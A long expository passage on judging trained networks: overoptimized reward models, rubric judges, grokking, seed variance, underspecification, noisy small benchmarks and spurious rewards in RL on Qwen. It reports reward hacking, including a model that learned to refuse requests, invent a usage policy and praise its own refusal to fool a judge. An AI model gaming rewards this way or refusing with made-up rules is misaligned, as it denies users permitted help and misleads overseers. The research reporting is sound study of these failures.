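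The learning rate schedule mattered too. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best pretraining loss, but lowering it over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best results after fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for not lowering it at all, and tests this on billion-weight models trained on 2 trillion tokens.

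A developer who plans to fine-tune a model should therefore rank its checkpoints by their expected score after fine-tuning. This score depends on the fine-tuning procedure as well as the checkpoint. A smaller fine-tuning learning rate can delay the point at which more pretraining starts to hurt, but the model may then learn the new task less well.

### Past the peak of the true reward

Training on a reward can go too far in a similar way. The standard experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Developers often reward a language model with the score of a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million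 to 3 billion weights, on its preferences, and then trained a language model to score well on a proxy.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained policy from the starting one. The gold score under reinforcement learning fitted

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. *R* measures the gain over the starting policy, so *R*(0) = 0 by definition. (The formula probably fails very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.)

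The gain peaks where its derivative is zero, at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1). It returns to zero at *d* = *e*^(α/β), which is *e* ≈ 2.7 times as far. At twice the peak distance, the policy keeps 61% of its best gain, so it can be far past its best checkpoint and still comfortably beat its starting weights. Without a penalty on divergence, *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the formula holds that far, a run could therefore last more than twice as long as it should before the policy stopped beating its starting weights.

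Adding a penalty on divergence left the gold score about the same at any given distance from the start, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

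A proxy can have errors without causing the gold score to peak and then fall. If the errors are independent, normally distributed noise, part of the measured gain isn't real, as when developers pick the best of twenty networks, but the gold score never falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which the proxy score is too high by the same amount for every answer, so the ranking is still correct. The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors favour the kinds of answers that training makes more common. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, optimizing a proxy harder either moves the true reward in one direction throughout or makes it change direction exactly once. The theorem covers methods that choose among a finished model's outputs, so it doesn't strictly apply to checkpoints.

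Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far it is worth going. In their model, a policy with divergence *K* from the starting one, guided by *M* comparisons between answers, can gain at most

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and give no information about the rest. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, increasing *K* further can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons extend the useful divergence by only about 2.3 nats. The formula's dependence on *M* fitted their experiments well, which used a 70-billion-weight gold model. However, they too chose or reweighted a fixed model's answers and didn't compare training checkpoints.

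### Judges with checklists

More recent experiments have found the same peak with a different kind of reward. For questions without a single right answer, developers may write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good response, and have a language model judge which criteria a response meets.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with a weaker judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers on a separate medical benchmark. The model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the weaker judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, its score from the stronger judge fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

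A constant bias in either judge couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues accept that the stronger judge's errors could change as the model changes, but the model's answers support their interpretation. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step slowed the decline. On the medical benchmark, it raised the average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1%, but the peak only from 31.2% to 31.5%. Keeping the checkpoint from step 240 would have worked about as well. But the cheap judge's scores don't show when the peak occurs, and the stronger judge costs 20 times as much.

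*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that whether the model peaked before the end of its run depended on the judge used in training. With a weak judge, the model's score on HealthBench, an outside medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a strong judge, the score was still improving at the last checkpoint.

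Even this steady improvement looks doubtful on another metric. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the final checkpoint of the strong-judge run to the base model, but judges who rated the answers as a whole, without a rubric, preferred the base model on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

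A gold score can also rise because the model has learned to fool the gold judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with language models as judges. When the training judge gave scores without reasoning first, the gold score eventually fell, as usual. When the training judge reasoned first, the gold score reached a very high level, but the trained model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment praising its own refusal. This fooled a different judge too, which preferred the trained model's creative writing to that of a much stronger model about 90% of the time.

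### When held-out accuracy arrives late

In all these cases, a checkpoint looks better than it is. The opposite happens in grokking. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described this in networks trained on small sets of examples generated by a rule. A network could fit its training examples, stay near chance on new ones for a long time, and then rise to perfect accuracy on them. Networks with smaller training sets needed more training before this happened.

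*Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) found a similar delay in a small network that classified handwritten digits. Its training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, while its test accuracy was still low. Test accuracy then rose quickly and peaked at a million steps. By 10 million steps it had fallen to 50%, although the network still classified every training image correctly. Someone looking only at training accuracy couldn't have identified the best checkpoint.

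A network with two weights can show how such a delay arises. Let its output be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and suppose the right answer is always *x*₁. In every training example *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, so *w*₂ has no effect on the training error. With a step size of 0.1, the error in *w*₁ shrinks by about 10% per step and is close to zero after 100 steps. Only weight decay changes *w*₂. If its strength is 0.001, *w*₂ shrinks by 0.01% per step and takes about 46,000 steps to fall from 10 to 0.1. Until then, the network does badly on any new example in which *x*₂ isn't zero.

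Doubling the weight decay would halve this delay, and starting *w*₂ at zero would remove it. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove that grokking occurs in a much more general linear setting, and that suitable training settings can lengthen or eliminate it. They conclude that grokking results from particular training conditions. Weight decay may also help with the later collapse, since *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that it reduced the drop in test accuracy in one of the two kinds of network studied.

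Grokking is probably a poor guide to most large training runs. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that in typical large-scale training, test performance closely follows training performance. Language models are also usually trained on each text about once, so *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) argues that the definition of grokking must change to apply to them. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) adapts it by dividing grammar test items according to what has already appeared in the model's training text. In models with 35 to 130 million weights, accuracy on five grammatical patterns rose first on the items that stood in for training data and later on the others.

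Poor held-out accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a run has failed, but it isn't a promising sign either. More training could not have helped the networks trained on random labels, because the labels had no pattern to learn.

### Ranking a checkpoint within its run

A checkpoint's *q* within its run depends on when the developers saved the others. In the handwritten-digit run, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would put 90% of them after the peak. The final checkpoint would then rank near the bottom, since most of the others would come from before the collapse was complete. Saving one whenever the number of steps doubled would give 24 checkpoints, with only 4 after the peak. The final checkpoint would then rank much higher, because it would beat most of the early ones. The metric itself, the step at which it peaked and how far it has fallen since are more informative than *q*.

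Comparing a run's checkpoints by one metric can show that training made progress up to some step, and whether it later lost ground. It can't show whether training differently would have produced a better model, because every checkpoint comes from the same run. Watts and colleagues had to go back to an earlier checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B and train it differently to find out that the standard recipe for the end of training had left the model unnecessarily fragile.

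The maze designers face the same limit. They can learn from run 1 that checkpoint B is better than agent A at finding exits, but not that the same architecture can do as well as agent D.

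## How does it compare with other seeds and other architectures?

To learn whether the same architecture could have done better, we have to train it again. The easiest way is to change only the seed. In the invented maze example, agents A, C and D share the same mazes, reward, architecture and *recipe* (the optimiser, step size, length of training and other settings).

The reference class is every network the recipe could have produced, and *μ* is the probability that the recipe produces each one. We don't have to invent this measure, because each new run is a random draw from it. If 3 of 50 reruns score at least as well as the network in question, its *q* is about 6%.

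Comparing seeds can't reveal a fault in something all the runs share, such as a reward for the wrong thing. The CoinRun agents from different seeds all tended to run past the moved coin, so even the best of them might have been a poor coin collector.

The spread across seeds also depends on what the seed controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that take in images and text, the three seeds changed the starting weights but not the order of the training examples, because the program never passed the seed to the code that shuffles them. The measured spread therefore probably understates how much full reruns would vary.

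### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run began with the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

The copies did almost equally well on MNLI, the standard test for this task. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, which has pairs of sentences that share their words but differ in grammar. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The table gives accuracy in percent across the 100 copies. The last three rows cover pairs where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, and guessing would get 50%.

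| Test | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| HANS, extra phrase such as "by the manager" | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| HANS, passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A network that answers yes whenever the words overlap would get 0% on all three kinds of HANS pair. Some copies nearly followed this rule, while others largely avoided it on two of the three kinds. Test noise can't explain the difference, because even with only 100 swapped pairs, an accuracy of 19% would have a standard error of about 4 points, whereas the copies' accuracies had a standard deviation of 17 points.

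Every copy failed on passives, and even the best one gets at least 96% of the pairs wrong. Yet if few others tied with it, its *q* is at most a few percent, so it is well adapted by that standard. To find out whether a network like BERT can do better, we would need to change the recipe, the data or the architecture.

In later work described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 copies by whether low-loss paths through weight space connected them. This gave essentially the same two groups as sorting the copies by their accuracy on overlapping words, so a search of the low-loss region around a bad copy would probably have missed the good ones.

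### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described the general form of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. This becomes a problem when those networks behave differently elsewhere, because the held-out score provides no basis for choosing among them.

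Researchers trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Across the 50 copies, every correlation between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on a set of corrupted images had a confidence interval that included zero. So choosing the copy with the best ordinary accuracy would have been a poor way to get one that is accurate on pixelated images.

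More pretraining didn't remove the variation between copies. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network that had already learned from 300 million images. These copies handled corrupted images much better on average, but their accuracy on images with altered contrast still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across copies, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

Underspecification differs from a conflict between the training data and the intended task. D'Amour and colleagues describe a case of such conflict, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious ones. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, so a network may have to use it to do best on those images, and we would expect reruns to share the fault. With underspecification, nothing in the data favours a bad cue over a good one, so different seeds may settle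 on different cues.

Variation between seeds is therefore good evidence of underspecification, but agreement between them is weak evidence against it. A CoinRun agent that followed the coin would have earned full reward in training, so the reward didn't force any agent to run right. Agents trained from different seeds ran right anyway, presumably because the architecture or the optimiser has a bias towards that behaviour that doesn't depend on the seed, and changing the seed can't reveal such a bias.

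D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in medical networks, though the evidence is more mixed. Ten networks that detect eye disease, which differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning, varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The smaller number of images was unlikely to explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Ten networks that classify skin conditions were tested on four skin types, and their variation was clearly greater than chance would produce on only one (*p* = 0.03). Four independent tests would give at least one result that low by chance about 11% of the time, and the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

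### Is a lucky seed a better network?

Differences between seeds on a standard test usually mean much less than they seem to. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. After 64 passes through the data, average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. That gap alone does not show that some seeds are worth searching for.

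Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage came almost entirely from which images happened to be in the first half.

He also worked out how much of the spread is real. Let *εᵢ* be the share of runs that misclassify image *i*. If a run's mistakes on different images are independent, the variance in accuracy on *n* images is

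noise variance = (1/*n*²) Σ *εᵢ*(1 − *εᵢ*)

This would be the variance on the test even if every run had the same expected accuracy on new images. Real differences between the runs add to it, and we can estimate their variance by subtraction:

real variance = *n*/(*n* − 1) × (observed variance − noise variance)

The table gives standard deviations in percentage points. The last two rows each come from 1,000 fine-tuning runs, on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

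| Training | Observed on the test | Estimated real difference |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Running the fine-tuning many times and keeping the best network makes sense for BERT-large, because its runs really differ. It would achieve very little for BERT-base, because its 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points above average on the test.

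These results agree with those of McCoy and D'Amour. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, and the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary images but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. He reports that nobody knows why such shifts increase the variation. Underspecification offers at least a partial explanation, since training pushes every run towards a good score on photographs but constrains its behaviour on sketches much less.

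The subtraction needs many runs to estimate each *εᵢ*. A developer with three seeds can instead check whether the best seed on one set of questions is also the best on another, as Jordan did with the two halves.

### Thirty questions

The noise is much worse on the small tests that developers use for mathematical reasoning. A test made from one year of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, has 30 questions. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 9 percentage points, and each question is worth 3.3 points.

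Suppose one network solves 15 of 30 questions and another solves 18. If their results differ on nine questions, the second network solved six that the first missed and missed three that the first solved. Two equally good networks that differed on nine questions would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time, so the 10-point lead is very weak evidence that the second network is better.

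Language models add another source of noise because they usually choose each token at random from their predicted probabilities, so the same network can score differently on the same questions. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), one small model scored 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% on AIME 2024 with three different random seeds for generating answers, even though each score was an average over eight attempts at every question. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) calls accuracy comparisons on 30 questions "questionable" for this reason.

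*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) retested published models under the same conditions, running each AIME test ten times. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B, which many developers had tried to improve with reinforcement learning, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. If each run had used a new random sample of 30 questions, the expected standard deviation would have been 8.3 points. The observed figure is smaller because the questions stayed the same, and the model solves some of them nearly every time and others almost never. Repeating the test averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but the score still depends on which 30 questions are on the test.

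Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests from further training of R1-Distill. In the retest, one Open-RS model averaged 28.9% on AIME 2024, only 0.2 points above the original. DeepScaleR beat the original by 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025, with standard errors of about 2.6 and 2.1 for the randomness in the answers. Among these descendants of the 1.5-billion-weight model, Hochlehnert and colleagues found robust, significant gains across the tests only in DeepScaleR.

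A model's score can also depend on the computer it runs on. The same model's AIME score differed by as much as 8 points between computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. A difference between a new result and one copied from an earlier paper may therefore be due to the machines rather than the models.

All these repeats were of the test, not the training. The DeepScaleR result is good evidence that one network is better than the network it came from, but weaker evidence about the training recipe, because a second training run might have turned out differently.

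### How much do language models vary from run to run?

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with the same data and recipe, changing only the seed. The networks always chose the most probable next token, so the spread in their scores came from training. That spread was roughly twice the error bar that researchers usually quote, which doesn't cover differences between runs. The researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences between recipes that were too small to distinguish from this spread.

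Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained Pythia language models from scratch in five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Two of the ten models with 410 million weights were outliers, and those were the only runs in which the loss suddenly jumped during training.

But networks with similar scores still gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions between networks trained from different seeds, using a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the end of training, it was only about 0.5. Two such networks may be equally well adapted by overall accuracy, but someone who cares about a particular group of questions has good reason to prefer one of them.

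Larger models are rerun far less often. According to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), researchers comparing pretraining methods at 1 to 8 billion weights rarely repeat a run with a new seed. Its own experiments mostly used three seeds at up to 3.1 billion weights. In one configuration with 1.3 billion weights, two runs converged and the third diverged. A study with a single seed would have either missed the divergence or mistaken it for the normal result.

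How many runs are enough depends on the size of the effect:

- *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web pages by pretraining a 400-million-weight model five times on each. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004. The worst run on the better data beat the best run on the other, so five seeds were plenty.
- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text helps a 3-billion-weight model. With three seeds, the gain in average accuracy on a broad set of tasks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. But on a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so three seeds couldn't establish even its direction.

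An average over a few seeds can also hide two distinct outcomes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump if the next run happened to land in the successful group. Variation between seeds can therefore make an ability look *emergent*, the term researchers use for abilities that appear abruptly with scale.

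Pretraining 80 large models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers approximated it by making 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomizing the weights in each copy's last attention layer and output layer, and training the copies further. When 10% of the new data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, one group of copies stayed near 0% on that test because it never learned to answer in the required format. The other group reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The training loss showed no such split. Because the copies shared most of their starting weights, we can't infer from this experiment how often full pretraining would produce two groups.

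With only three seeds, it is easy to miss that some runs succeed and others fail. If 80% of runs succeed, all three will succeed 51% of the time and all three will fail 0.8% of the time, so about half of such studies would have only one kind of outcome.

### Equal in what?

Comparing architectures is harder than comparing seeds, because matching two architectures in one respect makes them differ in another. It makes sense to match the number of weights if memory is limited, the training data if text is scarce, and the compute if computing time is the main constraint.

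Comparing networks at equal data and at equal compute can give opposite results, even for two sizes of the same basic design. The scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted predicts that, after training on 20 billion tokens, a network with 10 billion weights will have a loss of 2.33 and one with 1 billion weights will have a loss of 2.53. But training compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so the larger network uses ten times as much. With the same compute as the smaller network, it can train on only 2 billion tokens, and its predicted loss rises to 2.80, which is worse than the smaller network's 2.53.

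The same choice arises with a network's shape. Zhao, Qin and colleagues cite work by Petty and colleagues on tasks that require combining familiar parts in new ways. Deeper networks often generalise better on these tasks, but shallower, wider networks may be preferable when the compute budget is fixed.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compares several architectures at 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens. Equal size and data don't guarantee equal compute, because architectures can differ in computation per token. The paper also reports that changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data can move test accuracy by 2 to 4 points at this scale. Researchers often report architectural gains of about 2 points. If runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, reducing the standard error of the difference between two architectures to 1 point takes eight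 runs of each.

To get clearer results, Allen-Zhu built artificial tasks that each test one skill. One task is to follow a chain of links without writing down the steps, and another is to memorise invented biographies. The best architecture depended on the skill. *Linear* models, which compress the earlier text into a memory of fixed size, could store about 40% more facts than transformers, but transformers could follow chains two to four times as long.

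The ranking also depended on a minor component. Mamba2, a popular linear model, did better than an older one called GLA, but Mamba2 includes a small operation that mixes information from neighbouring tokens. Removing it brought Mamba2 down to GLA's level. Adding a fuller version, which Allen-Zhu calls a *Canon layer*, put GLA ahead of Mamba2 on the artificial tasks and level with it on ordinary text. So Mamba2's original lead came largely from this operation.

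An architecture could excel at artificial tasks such as chains of links and still be mediocre at ordinary language. Allen-Zhu relies on these tasks partly because all the models trained on ordinary text did no better than guessing on a simple two-link problem in English, so that problem couldn't be used to rank them. He reports that preliminary runs with up to 8 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens agree with his main findings.

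### Untuned baselines

Two methods can have the same number of weights and the same amount of data and compute, but one can still be tuned less carefully than the other. People who invent a new method usually spend weeks adjusting its settings, and may run the older method with settings from someone else's paper.

Comparing two methods at identical settings favours whichever one the settings happen to suit, which can exaggerate the difference between them or reverse it. Suppose optimiser X reaches a loss of 3.00 at its best learning rate, 0.001, and optimiser Y reaches 2.99 at its best rate, 0.004. Suppose also that a learning rate four times too high or too low raises the loss of either by 0.04. If we run both at 0.004, Y's loss is lower by 0.05, five times its real advantage. If we run both at 0.001, X's loss is lower by 0.03.

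Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimisers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Inventors of newer optimisers had claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser carefully, the best speed-up was about 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion weights and only 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. The ranking could also change late in a run as the learning rate came down, so the optimiser that led halfway through might not be the best at the end.

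Tuning and reruns with new seeds compete for the same compute. *SPICE* (2026), a study of pretraining spread across many machines, used one seed per configuration and spent the compute on tuning instead. A related study of 134-million-weight models had found that the standard deviation of validation loss between seeds was at most 0.011. When seeds vary that little, a bad learning rate can easily do more harm than a bad seed, so tuning is probably the better use of compute. With only one seed per configuration, though, a difference of 0.01 between two methods would be uninterpretable, because a change of seed could easily produce it.

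A fair comparison should state how many combinations of settings the researchers tried for each method and how they chose among them. Giving each method the same number of trials is a reasonable default, but it favours methods with few settings to adjust. Whether that is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who has to pay for the tuning should count ease of tuning as an advantage, while someone studying the best a method can do should tune each method until further trials stop helping.

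### Which architectures belong on the list?

A sceptic can object that any finite list of architectures is arbitrary, because there are endlessly many possible designs and researchers compare only the few they happen to know. The best of five architectures may only be better than four bad ones, and a sixth could soon outperform it.

One reply is to make the claim relative to what a developer could have built with the same budget. If *B* is the budget, the network's shortfall is

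max *F*(*w′*) − *F*(*w*), where *w′* ranges over the networks that a procedure costing at most *B* could be expected to produce

The cost has to include tuning and abandoned runs. Otherwise a developer who trained 50 networks and kept one would appear to have spent no more than a developer who trained only one. This version also shows whether the money could have bought something better.

Nobody can try everything that a large budget allows, so the best possible score is unknown. In practice, we compare a network with published recipes, and each one gives only a lower limit on how far the network falls short of that score. If a rival with the same budget scores 4 points higher, the shortfall is at least 4 points. If no known rival scores higher, the shortfall could still be above zero. It is safer to claim that a network beats a named, well-tuned rival by a stated margin, because a new architecture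 can't make that claim false.

"Could have built" also leaves open whether the developers had to know about the design. A Canon layer adds very little computation, so developers who trained GLA without one had enough compute to add it. Their network fell short if the reference class includes every design they had the compute to train, but it may have been a good choice if the class includes only designs they knew about.

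## Did the training objective produce the good performance?

A high score after training doesn't show that the reward produced it. The network may have improved for another reason during the same training, such as learning the format of the questions. It would then pass Lauder's historical test, because it outperformed its base model after the new reward was introduced, even if the reward contributed nothing to the improvement.

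To find out what the reward did, we need a reference class of networks that started from the same base model and went through the same procedure with a different or empty objective. A *sham reward*, which carries no information about correctness, plays the part of a placebo. If *F* is the score after each kind of training, the total gain splits in two:

*F*(true) − *F*(base) = [*F*(true) − *F*(sham)] + [*F*(sham) − *F*(base)]

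The information in the reward accounts for the difference in performance between the network trained on the true reward and the one trained on the sham reward. Any difference between the sham-trained network and the base network comes from the rest of the training procedure.

If we trained a maze agent from random weights and decided its rewards by coin toss, it would probably end up about as bad as the untrained agent F, because it would have no useful habits to strengthen. Language models, by contrast, usually start reinforcement learning with many useful habits from pretraining.

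### Rewards from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that specialises in mathematics. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which samples a group of answers to each question and gives answer *i* an *advantage*

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

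GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Shao and colleagues changed only the rule for awarding the reward, which was always 0 or 1. The base model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, and the table gives the gains after 300 steps.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
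| Incorrect | A wrong answer that was the base model's most common one | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced 74% as much gain as rewarding correct answers. Even if most of the rewarded answers happened to be right, that wouldn't explain the gain, because most of the penalised answers would have been right too.

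The result didn't carry over to other families of models. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the sham rewards or got worse, and the OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards. A researcher who tried a new reward only on Qwen could easily credit it with a gain that random rewards would also have produced. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods that use very little supervision. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on others.

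### A habit of writing Python

Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this change would have raised the score by about 10 points, or nearly half the gain. On average across the rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from questions where the model switched from ordinary language to code.

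Shao and colleagues also made the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Format rewards stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when only answers without Python could earn them. But rewards for incorrect answers helped just as much on MATH-500 with that restriction, so the habit of using code can't be the whole explanation. The model also learned to repeat itself less.

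With correct rewards, by contrast, the share of answers with code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. Similar scores can therefore result from different changes in what the network does.

### Clipping or drift?

A random reward doesn't depend on whether an answer uses code, so something else must have pushed the model towards code. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can raise the probability of a token. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Because likely tokens can gain more probability, clipping may strengthen the model's common habits even when the average advantage is zero.

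Without a bias of this kind, random rewards would act like genetic drift. Suppose the share of answers with code wanders with no preferred direction until it reaches 0 or 100%. Starting from 65%, it would end at 100% in 65% of runs and at 0% in the rest. If the accuracies with and without code stayed fixed, the score would rise by 11.5 points in the runs that ended at 100% and fall by 21.4 in the others. Most runs would improve, but the average score over all runs wouldn't change.

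We therefore have to average over many seeds. Shao and colleagues gave random rewards with four different probabilities between 0.001 and 0.7, and accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points with each. If each of the four runs had a 65% chance of drifting towards code, all four would do so 18% of the time. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer improved accuracy robustly, though some runs still improved by chance.

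Chen, Li and colleagues got the opposite result in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025). In their repeated runs with the same model, accuracy could fall with clipping and often rose without it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That ratio is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. With random rewards, the larger part has no consistent direction. Small pushes in the same direction add up in proportion to the number of steps, while random pushes add up only in proportion to the square root of that number. A steady push could therefore overtake random ones 17 times its size after about 290 steps.

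Chen and colleagues agree that clipping makes the model concentrate on fewer kinds of answer, but they deny that this concentration makes it more accurate, since accuracy also rose in unclipped runs where the answers became more varied. The February 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues still presents clipping as the explanation. The two groups used different training software, and runs without clipping vary a lot, so neither set of runs is conclusive.

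### Had Qwen seen the test?

If the MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data, sham rewards might only have helped it recall the answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which was too recent to be in Qwen's pretraining data, Qwen reproduced none of the problems.

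The gains from random rewards partly follow this pattern. Random rewards raised scores by 21.4 points on MATH-500 and 10.2 on AIME 2024, where Qwen reconstructed 20% of the problems. On AIME 2025, where it reconstructed none, rewards other than those for correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. But scores on tests as small as AIME are very noisy.

For a cleaner test, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's arithmetic. They conclude that the leak explains the gains on MATH-500. However, long sums differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, so a habit that helps with MATH-500 might not help with sums even if MATH-500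 had never leaked.

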